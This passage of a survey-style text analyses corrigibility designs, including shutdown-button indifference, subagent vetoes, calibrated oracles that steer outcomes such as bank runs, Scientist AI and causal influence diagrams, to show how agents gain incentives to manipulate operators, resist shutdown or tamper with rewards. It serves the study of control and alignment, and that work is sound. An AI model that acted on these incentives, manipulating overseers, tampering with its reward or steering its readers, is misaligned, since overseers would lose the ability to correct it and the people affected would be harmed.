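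v<sub>d</sub>(d′) = Σ<sub>b</sub> P(b | do(d)) × E[U | do(d′), do(b)]

where b is either "press" or "no press". (Path-specific objectives, which count only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths, pursue a similar aim.)

Their example has four actions. Without a press, utility is the number of paperclips, and with one, it rewards shutting down.

| Action | Does a press follow? | Utility with a press | Utility without a press |
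|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | No | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 0 | 9 |

No single action is optimal. If the agent makes ten paperclips, the button will certainly be pressed, and in that case it would have done better to shut down immediately. If it shuts down immediately, the button won't be pressed, and it would have done better to make ten paperclips. If the button is pressed with probability p, shutting down immediately is worth 10p and making ten paperclips is worth 10(1 − p). These are equal when p = ½, so the agent must choose each action half the time. Each is then worth 5, compared with 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it.

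The agent leaves the button alone, as intended. But its actual utility is always 0, never the 5 it calculated, because nobody presses the button when it shuts down immediately, and somebody does when it makes paperclips.

A longer version of the game is harder to solve. The agent has ten steps, and a person presses the button once there are eight paperclips. With a press, utility is the number of steps the agent spends off. Taylor and Olah propose making seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then shutting down, for a value of 5. But at the same chance of a press, an agent could make eight, look at the button, and continue only if nobody has pressed it, which is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. If p is the chance of a press, the two strategies that can balance are shutting down immediately, worth 10p, and making paperclips until a press, worth 10(1 − p) + 2p. Both are worth about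 5.6 at p = 5/9. The agent's actual average utility is only 5/9 × 2, or about 1.1.

An agent that ignores its effect through the button also ignores signs of whether the button will be pressed. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip, worth 3 if the button is pressed, or a staple, worth 2 if it isn't. Somebody presses the button exactly when the coin lands heads. An agent that used the coin would average ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5. Under Taylor and Olah's rule, the agent treats the chance of a press as ½ whatever the coin shows, so it values a paperclip at 1.5 and a staple at 1. It always makes the paperclip and averages 1.5. Designers would like an agent to start winding down safely when it sees people getting ready to stop it, and this one carries on, though ignoring the coin is arguably what the rule demands, since the coin matters only through the button.

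*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes a simpler method, which fixes the probability of a press in advance but still treats the press as evidence about the outcome. The agent therefore has a reason to manage the news again, as it did with the fixed weights in Arbital's formula. If the fixed probability is 1/10 in the setback example, leaving people alone scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7 and frightening them scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3.

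### Two subagents, each with a veto

Wentworth and Lorell place two subagents inside the AI. The first maximises ordinary utility under do(no press), and the second maximises shutdown utility under do(press). The AI takes an action only if both agree, and otherwise takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

Each subagent acts as if it knew whether the button will be pressed, so each is willing to bet all its influence on that outcome. The first agrees to obey the second if the button is pressed, and the second agrees to obey the first if it isn't. Until that is settled, each can veto anything that leaves it worse off than the default. The second subagent would therefore normally block a successor that ignores shutdown, whereas the balancing term would not. Neither subagent sees any point in manipulating the button, because in its model nothing affects the button. Wentworth and Lorell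 are least certain of this last claim.

A commenter challenged it with three equally likely scenarios. In the first the button is pressed, in the second it is not, and each outcome is worth 0 to both subagents. In the third the AI wins a lottery and gains control of the button, an outcome worth 6 to the first subagent and −6 to the second. If the subagents agree never to press the button in the third scenario, the first subagent's average over cases without a press rises from 0 to 3, and the second's average over cases with a press rises from −3 to 0. Both would accept the deal, so the button would not be pressed when the AI won the lottery.

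Wentworth and Lorell answered that this calculation conditions on the button. Under an intervention, the third scenario has probability 1/3 for both subagents whatever the AI plans to do in it. The first subagent therefore expects 6/3 = 2 and the second expects −2, with or without the deal. The commenter accepted this.

Taylor's objections are harder to answer. According to one reply, the AI will bet heavily that the button is independent of the person pressing it. Wentworth and Lorell would first try adding a third subagent that has an accurate model and only tries to profit from the internal bets, but they don't know whether this would bring back an interest in the button. The first subagent also expects the button to stay up when somebody pushes it, so it has the same reason as Taylor's agent to prevent people from resisting by other means.

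The veto causes problems of its own. If doing nothing is the default and also suits the shutdown subagent best, the AI never does anything. A subagent could threaten to veto everything unless it got a larger share of influence, or try to disable the other one. Wentworth and Lorell also say that the AI won't care if it kills the operators as a side effect, since nothing in the design makes it value the operators or keep the button working.

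All these repairs need an agent that evaluates interventions correctly, but a language model may reason in some other way. The discussion under *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* takes up this issue for Hudson's design, which gives an agent a small bonus for accepting corrections. A reply there suggests fine-tuning the model on causal decision-making or writing it into the principles used in training, but also raises the concern that this wouldn't be robust.

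### Proposals that give up indifference

Many researchers have since turned to other approaches. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem. It contrasts indifference with the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where the agent is unsure what its goal is and takes a person's wish to switch it off as evidence that continuing would be bad. This agent wants the switch to work because it learns from the press, and an intervention would prevent that learning. It can also respond to early signs of a press. But its incentive to keep the switch working weakens if the person acts irrationally or the agent is too sure of its goal.

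Thorstad uses a similar idea to argue that Thornley's theorem proves less than it seems to. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that prefers to keep running may prefer to stop when someone asks it to, because the request suggests that disaster is near or because the agent cares about respecting the request. This argument works only if the agent already cares about people or their preferences, whereas indifference is supposed to work for an agent whose goals are wrong.

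Another approach gives obedience strict priority. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several utility functions, with the ordinary task last, so that no gain on the task can outweigh even a small loss of deference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. A strict ranking avoids the exact balance that indifference requires, but it can't make stopping harmless. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that such a solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the transition to a safe state. It also describes a March 2026 proposal by Vincent Conitzer for an agent whose primary goal is to be switched off. Such an agent might do harm to get itself shut down, as Soares and colleagues feared.

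Thornley's own solution is an agent with incomplete preferences, which prefers one outcome to another only if both last equally long. It therefore never prefers a longer life to a shorter one. As Thorstad explains, Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents towards such preferences with a measure called Neutrality, which is highest when every possible run length is equally likely. A second measure, Usefulness, compares the coins an agent collects in a run of a given length with the most it could collect in that time. Thorstad objects that a neutral agent able to extend its run from two steps to five would do so only half the time, however many coins the longer run would bring.

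Neutrality also fixes only how often each length occurs, not in which cases. Suppose good and bad luck are equally likely, a long run yields 10 coins with good luck and 0 with bad, a short run always yields 1, and the agent learns its luck before it chooses. If it chooses the long run when its luck is good and the short run when its luck is bad, the two lengths remain equally likely and its Neutrality is still perfect. The average yield of its long runs rises from 5 to 10, which raises its Usefulness. This makes no difference in a grid without luck, but elsewhere an agent could score perfectly on Neutrality and still decide, case by case, when it stops.

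## Can a calibrated predictor steer the events it predicts?

Another way to avoid the problems with an off switch is to build an AI that only answers questions, which researchers call an oracle. A natural requirement for an oracle is calibration, meaning that events to which it assigns probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, rain should fall on 30% of the days for which it forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

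Calibration is an expectation constraint. Over all the cases where the forecast is p, the average of Y − p must be 0, where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This fixes the average difference between the outcome and the forecast, but it doesn't fix the outcome. A predictor can therefore satisfy the constraint by fitting its forecasts to how often the events would happen anyway, or by publishing forecasts that cause the events to happen as often as predicted.

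### Why scoring rules reward honesty

Designers usually train a predictor with a scoring rule, which grades each forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. Squared error is an example. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

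The term (p − q)² is 0 only when the forecast is honest. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can't change it if the forecast can't affect q. Most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast has no such effect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

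If the forecast affects q, the forecaster gains by making the event more predictable, since q(1 − q) falls from 0.25 at q = ½ to 0 at q = 0 or 1. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the probabilities are more extreme. It warns that because dead people are easier to predict than living ones, this incentive could, in the worst case, threaten human survival.

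### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. In a simple version, a run has probability 0.1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.98 otherwise.

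| Published forecast | Probability of a run | Calibrated? | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | No | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | No | 0.164 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | Yes | 0.0196 |

A predictor that minimises its error therefore publishes 0.98 and causes the run. Among 100 such banks, about 98 would suffer a run instead of 10, and the forecasts would still be perfectly calibrated. If an alarming forecast never saves a bank, 88 of those runs happen only because of the forecast.

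The logarithmic rule, which corresponds to the loss used to train language models, leads to the same choice. Its expected loss is about 0.33 for a forecast of 0.1 and 0.10 for a forecast of 0.98.

A designer could reverse the choice by adding a penalty of 0.1 for every run. The totals are 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1 for the reassuring forecast and 0.0196 + 0.098 = 0.1176 for the alarming one. The rule remains proper in the usual sense because the penalty doesn't depend on the forecast. But the predictor now has a direct incentive to prevent runs, and the designer has to know in advance which events are bad and how bad they are.

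### Honest forecasts and the best-scoring ones

A bank has two calibrated forecasts to choose from, but a predictor may do better with a forecast that isn't calibrated. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) distinguishes two properties of a model whose predictions affect outcomes. A model is performatively stable if, on the data that results from using it, no other model would have a lower error. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when we judge each model on the data that would result from using that model.

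Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads with probability 0.62 + 0.2 × (p − 0.5), where p is the forecast probability of heads. The stable forecast is 0.65, which makes the true probability 0.65 and the expected squared error 0.2275. The optimal forecast is 0.70, even though it raises the true probability only to 0.66. The predictor exaggerates because moving the coin further from 50% makes it slightly easier to predict, which lowers the expected squared error to 0.2260.

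Developers often deal with changing data by retraining, which means deploying a model, collecting the outcomes and fitting a new model to them. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the data don't respond too sharply to the model and the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. For instance, if an event happens exactly when the forecast is below one half, retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. They also prove that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have little influence. The result doesn't guarantee this for the bank, where moving the forecast from just below one half to one half raises the probability of a run by 0.88.

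Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a better scoring rule could restore honesty. They call a forecast a fixed point if it equals the forecaster's own probability for the event after the forecast is published. For any strictly proper scoring rule, they construct a case where the only fixed point scores lower than some other forecast. They also prove that, when the effect of forecasts varies smoothly and at random, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the range, such as 0 or 1.

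Their own version of the bank run has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under squared error, the best forecast is 1, which raises the probability of a run to 0.946 but still overstates it. Its expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 0.1 or 0.9.

For events with two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the probability responds to the forecast. Such a rule is hard to use in practice because it must make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. It also favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so an almost perfectly honest predictor may choose the run. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen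 effects, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

Asking for a forecast under each possible response doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a regulator can guarantee a bank's deposits, which makes the probability of a run 0.3, or do nothing, which makes it 0.98. The regulator picks the option with the lower forecast probability. If the predictor is honest, the regulator guarantees the deposits and the predictor's expected error is 0.21. If the predictor falsely says that a run is certain under a guarantee, the regulator does nothing, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected error is 0.0196. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm with showing in 2010 that proper rules can reward such misreporting.

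Two other approaches do better. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend training procedures, such as retraining, that hold the probability of the event fixed while they adjust the forecast. Under suitable conditions, these procedures reach a fixed point without selecting it for its score. In the simple bank example, a forecast that starts at 0.3 settles at 0.1, and one that starts at 0.6 settles at 0.98. The predictor therefore has no incentive to cause a bank run, but it can still cause one, depending on where training starts.

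### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns nothing by influencing its readers. A random event E, called an erasure, occurs with some small probability. If it doesn't occur, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0 and then read its answer. If it does, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value and scores the answer with a proper rule. With F as the quantity in question, o as the answer, and I<sub>E</sub> equal to 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

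I<sub>E</sub> × S(F, o)

The oracle's best answer is E[F | E], the value it expects F to take if nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't affect F, so honesty is optimal again.

To profit from its influence, an ordinary oracle relies on a causal path that runs from the answer to the readers, from the readers to the outcome, and from the outcome to the score. An erasure cuts this path between the answer and the readers. On every other occasion, the fixed reward of 0 cuts it between the outcome and the score. The path from the answer to the outcome remains intact whenever people read the answer, so the oracle keeps its influence and loses only the reason to use it. (Counterfactually uninfluenceable learning relies on the same idea, since its standard comes from a world that the agent's actions can't reach.)

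With this protection, operators who erase one answer in 100 must ask 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples. They must also ensure that the erased cases resemble the ones they care about. An oracle can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody tests the treatment even when the oracle's answer is erased. If the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first will predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

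The answers also describe what would happen if nobody read them, so they can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones. For example, if a company would have made 6, the network learned to predict 6, but publishing that prediction changed the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only accurate published prediction would have been 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

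An oracle with no incentive to cause harm can therefore still cause it. Suppose depositors are already nervous, so that a bank run has probability 0.6 if nobody publishes a forecast. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 0.6, and when the newspaper prints this, the probability rises to 0.98. A published forecast of 0.1 would have been accurate and harmless, but the oracle has no incentive to give it.

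For some questions, the oracle should predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* observes that someone who asks about future risks wants warnings that prevent the predicted events. It also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model the oracle plans with, so the operators needn't withhold any real answers.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

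In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system built around a non-agentic predictor. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. Their design leaves out the goals and greatly limits the ways of affecting the world, though they acknowledge that agency might still arise in subtle ways.

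Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop this into a formal safety argument. They train the predictor to approximate the probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner would reach from a fixed dataset. Their main requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that no part of the training process may reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Developers may add those events to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

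Training gives such a predictor no reason to cause a bank run. But the requirement has to cover every stage of selection. Suppose a company trains two predictors on the same data, and one tends to publish 0.1 and the other 0.98. If the company tries both on real banks and keeps the more accurate one, it will keep the one that causes runs, even though neither learned to cause them. This is why Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing between versions this way.

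They don't ask the predictor to ignore its own influence, as a counterfactual oracle does. Instead, it must answer questions about interventions, such as how likely a run would be if the system published a forecast of q. A forecast for an event y is consistent if

q = P(y | do(forecast = q))

Both 0.1 and 0.98 satisfy this equation in the bank example. Separate software, called a scaffold, then chooses between them by explicit rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. It can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would make harm much more likely than publishing nothing. The system still steers the bank, because depositors' behavior depends on which forecast it publishes, if any, but people can now audit the rules it uses to choose.

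Bengio and colleagues also show that a calibrated predictor can have considerable influence over the events it predicts. In their example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the probability that it moves up equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between ¼ and ¾. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct. A predictor could publish ¾ whenever the number is below 50 and ¼ whenever it is above, which would keep the number near 50 while the predictor remained perfectly calibrated.

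Bengio and colleagues use a symmetry condition to rule out a predictor that steers the number to 50 from every starting point. If the predictor's prior doesn't distinguish a future from its mirror image, the predictor must treat the two alike, so any pull towards 50 on one side of zero requires an equal pull towards −50 on the other. They acknowledge that the predictor can still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. They prove that the exact Bayesian answer satisfies the condition, but a trained approximation may not.

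Their central theorem therefore concerns imperfect predictors. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous one by the product of two numbers: the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training, and the most that training could multiply this fraction. To suggest how small the first number might be, they imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot and must misjudge 10,000 separate replies for a plan to succeed. If one predictor in 100 made each mistake, independently of the others, the fraction making all of them would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They stress that this is only an illustration. The fraction is so small mostly because the mistakes are assumed to be independent, and a single flaw that caused all of them could be as common as one in 100.

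The theorem takes only a few lines to prove. The hard part is showing that both numbers are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue informally. The theorem addresses harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. A single accurate forecast can start a bank run, so protection against bank runs has to come from the scaffold.

### Objections to Scientist AI

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as agents, and questions how an AI that can't model itself could still predict the world. In theory, the 2026 design deals with self-modelling by including the system's own forecasts among the causes it reasons about. But ordinary historical data contain few examples of those forecasts affecting anything, so Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which a forecast changes the outcome and adding the results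 to the training data. It is not yet known whether a predictor would generalise from these to a real financial panic.

A deeper worry is that training might produce a predictor that pursues a goal internally, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a predictor would have to either make a coordinated set of errors, which should be rare, or reveal its reasoning in the system's explanations. They concede that some of its internal beliefs might never appear in those explanations.

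There is also commercial pressure to build agents. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, calls this the biggest practical objection until recently, and reports Bengio's belief that the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The guarantees in the 2026 paper cover only the predictor, and the paper leaves the safety of agents built on it to future work. An agent that uses the predictor to compare actions could predict the effects of publishing each forecast, and then publish whichever best served its own goal.

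## What do causal influence diagrams reveal about an agent's incentives?

A counterfactual oracle has no reason to manipulate its readers because no causal path runs from its answer through them to its score. Causal influence diagrams let a designer look for such paths in any system, often before it is built.

### Drawing a recommender

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, utility nodes represent what it tries to maximise, and structure nodes represent everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows.

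The system that recommends posts earns reward for clicks. Its diagram starts with a decision node D for the posts and a utility node U for the clicks. Some posts attract more clicks than others, so an arrow runs from D to U. Posts may also change the user's opinions, O, which affect what the user clicks on, so we add the arrows D → O and O → U. The full version in Everitt and colleagues also has a node for the user's original opinions, and the system observes a model of those opinions before it chooses the posts.

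The arrows in a causal influence diagram show only which variables may depend on which. A structural causal influence model adds the functions and probabilities of a structural causal model, but the decision has no function until the agent picks a policy.

Suppose apolitical posts leave every user calm, while political posts make half of users angry.

| | Clicks per apolitical post | Clicks per political post |
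|---|---|---|
| Calm user | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Angry user | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Apolitical posts earn 0.4 clicks each, and political posts earn ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.45. The system therefore shows political posts.

### The test for a control incentive

Does the system have an incentive to influence opinions, or do they just happen to change? To make this question precise, Everitt and colleagues imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through a variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if changing the first copy alone would change its expected utility. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is some decision d for which

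E[U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

Here X<sub>d</sub> is the value X would take under d, and U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> is the utility if X took that value while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision.

In the example, the system shows political posts and expects 0.45 clicks. If the user saw those posts but kept the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, the user would stay calm and expected clicks would fall to 0.3. The system therefore has a control incentive on opinions. This incentive also determines which posts it shows, because without the effect on opinions it would prefer apolitical posts, which have 0.4 expected clicks.

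Everitt and colleagues prove that a designer can check for such incentives without any numbers. A diagram with one decision admits a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that some choice of functions and probabilities for that diagram produces the incentive.

One half of the proof shows that the incentive requires a path from D through X to U. If no path runs from D to X, then in every case X has the same value whatever the agent does, so replacing X with X<sub>d</sub> changes nothing. If no path runs from X to U, then changing X never changes U. The argument holds case by case, so it relies on the equal outcomes condition and not merely on equal averages. For the other half, Everitt and colleagues take any diagram with such a path and construct a model in which the incentive exists.

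The test explains why rewarding the system for predicted clicks works. If a separate model predicts what the original user would click on, the arrow from influenced opinions to utility disappears. The predicted figures are 0.4 and 0.3, so the system shows apolitical posts. It still has a control incentive on the predicted clicks, which is why it still looks for posts the user would like. But the prediction must really describe the original user. A model trained on users whom earlier political posts had angered would predict 0.6 for political posts and bring the manipulation back. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. (A path-specific objective, by contrast, keeps the original reward and leaves out effects along chosen paths.)

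A path doesn't prove that an incentive exists. Suppose half of angry users click on 60% of political posts and the other half click on none. Angry users then average 0.3 clicks per political post, the same as calm ones. Anger changes how each user behaves but not the expected number of clicks. The definition of a control incentive compares averages, so the system has no control incentive on opinions. If the system learned to recognise users of the first kind, it would expect 0.45 clicks from showing them political posts, and the incentive would return. Removing an arrow is therefore safer than relying on effects that cancel. The graph also can't show how strong an incentive is.

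### Information and response

The same diagrams show what information would help an agent. A variable has value of information if the agent could achieve more by observing it before choosing. A variable has a response incentive if changing it would lead every optimal policy to choose differently in at least one case.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades. In the example, race affects which high school a student attends, which affects the student's education and, through it, their grades. Gender affects none of these. The predictor's inputs are gender and high school. Gender doesn't help it predict grades, but its predictions respond to race through the school. Removing the school from the inputs removes this response incentive. But race then has value of information, so the predictor would use race if that information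 became available, perhaps through an unexpected correlation with another input. With an off switch, designers usually want a response incentive, because they want the agent to stop when somebody presses it.

### Same probabilities, different incentives

Can a designer find these incentives from probabilities alone? Suppose now that political posts anger every user and apolitical posts anger nobody. Clicks depend only on the user's mood in model A and only on the post in model B.

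| | Model A: D → O → U | Model B: O ← D → U |
|---|---|---|
| Political post | Angry user, 0.6 clicks | Angry user, 0.6 clicks |
| Apolitical post | Calm user, 0.4 clicks | Calm user, 0.4 clicks |
| Political post, with do(user calm) | 0.4 clicks | 0.6 clicks |
| Control incentive on mood | Yes | No |

The models give the same probability to every combination of posts, moods and clicks under every policy. Therefore, if one model satisfies a constraint stated in terms of these probabilities, the other does too. Distinguishing the models would require intervening on the user's mood, since even an experiment that assigned posts at random would have the same distribution of results under both.

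The two systems behave identically, and their users are equally angry, until the systems have other options. If a regulator banned political posts, a system in model A could raise its clicks from 0.4 to 0.6 by angering users some other way, for example with inflammatory headlines, whereas a system in model B would gain nothing by doing this.

In a supplement to their paper, Everitt and colleagues describe two pairs of diagrams with this property. One diagram in the first pair lacks the arrow from X to utility, so it does not show a control incentive. In the second pair, reversing an arrow hides a response incentive. They point out that all four diagrams count as causal under older definitions of a causal influence diagram, including Heckerman and Shachter's. The chess game with a coin that responds to the swap is similar because it matched every probability in the real game but misrepresented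 what the agent could influence.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, studied people who adapt to a classifier that makes decisions about them. They proved that any procedure for designing classifiers that encourage real improvement rather than gaming must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, cite this work for the view that inferring incentives always requires causal assumptions, which goes somewhat further than the theorem. Models A and B are enough to show that control incentives require a causal model. Everitt and colleagues list the question of which other incentives strictly require one as a topic for future research.

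### Which arrows lead to reward tampering?

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies the test in the most detail. In its example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the program that calculates the reward mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and 1.

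Let A<sub>t</sub> be the agent's action at step t, S<sub>t</sub> the state of the grid, Θ<sub>t</sub> the current reward function and R<sub>t</sub> the reward. The designers want the agent to earn reward by moving diamonds, along paths such as A<sub>1</sub> → S<sub>2</sub> → R<sub>2</sub>. But the agent can also affect reward along the path A<sub>1</sub> → Θ<sub>2</sub> → R<sub>2</sub>, so it may have an incentive to change the reward function. An optimal standard agent sets both rewards to 1 and collects everything.

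| Design | Arrow removed | Incentive that may remain | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, foreseeing later changes | Future reward function → reward | Preserve the reward function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | The same, and future reward function → future action | None over the reward function | Passes the user and collects diamonds |
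| Direct learning | User's feedback → reward | Make the feedback more informative | Visits the user and collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | Actual reward function → reward | Learn what the reward function would have been | Collects diamonds |

The first two designs use current-reward-function optimisation, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s. The agent judges all future states by the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing directly from changing that function later. But its later actions will follow whichever reward function it has then. This leaves the path A<sub>1</sub> → Θ<sub>2</sub> → A<sub>2</sub> → S<sub>3</sub> → R<sub>3</sub>, which gives an agent that foresees the change a reason to prevent it. In the second design, the agent plans as if its current reward function would also guide its later actions, which removes this path. Holtman's agent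 takes much the same approach, planning as if its stop button had no effect.

In direct learning, the reward depends on what the user really wants, which the agent can't change, and feedback is only evidence about it. The counterfactual design uses the default-policy construction from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, and its default is to go to the user and stay there. In both designs, every path from the feedback to the reward passes through the agent's later actions, so the feedback is useful to the agent only for the information it contains. Seeking that information can still be dangerous, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. Direct learning also depends on the designer's assumptions about how feedback relates to what the user wants, and the agent can't check those assumptions against data.

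These results depend on which arrows the diagrams leave out. For instance, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read that function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

An agent can also tamper with the reward function's input instead of the function itself. In a second grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The path runs from the action through the camera and the observation to the reward. One remedy, proposed by Bill Hibbard in 2012, is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. This removes the arrow from the observation to the reward. An agent that knows it has taped up a picture doesn't believe it has found a diamond. The remedy works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

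### Value learning, redrawn

In the diagram for the agent that rewires its teachers, D is what the agent does to the teachers, V is the values they held beforehand, T is the answer they give, L is the reward function the agent learns, A is its later action, and U is utility. T depends on V and D, L depends on T, and U depends on L and A. Because of the path D → T → L → U, the agent can have an incentive to control the reward function it learns.

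Conservation of expected ethics only requires L to have the same average for every D, and it removes none of these arrows. To make learning uninfluenceable, the designer must delete the arrow from T to L and draw one from V to L. The agent then uses the answer only to choose its later action, along the path D → T → A → U.

In the earlier example, the agent earned 0.6 by hedging, 1 by specialising in the right values and 0 by specialising in the wrong ones. Before any penalties, it expects the following.

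| What the agent does | Reward function set by the answer | Reward function set by the original values |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Asks honestly | 1 | 1 |
| Rewires at random | 1 | 0.6 |
| Rewires to the opposite | 1 | 1 |

Rewiring the teachers at random no longer benefits the agent, because a coin flip contains no information about what they valued. Rewiring them to give opposite answers still does, because an agent that knows how its robot works can reverse each answer and recover the original. If building the robot carries a smaller penalty than asking the teachers, the agent builds it, learns what they used to value and pursues that. The new diagram removes the agent's incentive to falsify what it learns but keeps the arrow from D to T.

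Everitt and colleagues blur the distinction between uninfluenceable and unriggable processes when they introduce direct learning. They describe an uninfluenceable process as one whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does, but that is the definition of unriggability, the weaker condition. Their designs still meet the stronger condition, because their diagrams make the reward function depend on something the agent's actions can never affect.

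### Several decisions and several agents

The test covers a single decision. For an agent that acts repeatedly, a designer can hold the policies for all other decisions fixed, but this can miss incentives because those policies may adapt. The designer can instead treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, but this doesn't show which action an incentive belongs to, and it fails when there are several agents.

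Everitt and colleagues show this with a common design in reinforcement learning, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor's utility is the score, and no path runs from its action through the resulting state to that score, so the test finds no control incentive on the state. But training makes the critic's scores predict the real reward. Actions that lead to rewarding states therefore get high scores, and the actor behaves as if it wanted to control the state. According to *Discovering Agents* (2022), the single-decision test is reliable when no other mechanism adapts to the change in question. The paper also provides algorithms that use experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

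Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use the test to limit how far ahead an agent schemes. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, which gives the agent a control incentive on all later states and rewards. Under MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no control incentive on later states or rewards, so it gains nothing by preparing a trick that would bring reward several steps later. It still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's estimate of the current action. The overseer must also not base this estimate on how the agent's actions turned out, because the estimate would then act as a critic and carry later outcomes back into the agent's training.

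### Recovering the graph from a trained agent

The test requires a correct causal graph, and we may not have one for a trained system. Richens and Everitt (2024) study whether the graph can be recovered from the agent's own behaviour. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they prove that an agent which adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. For almost all decision problems of the kind they consider, the agent's optimal policies under those changes determine the graph and the probabilities of everything that affects utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is only approximate.

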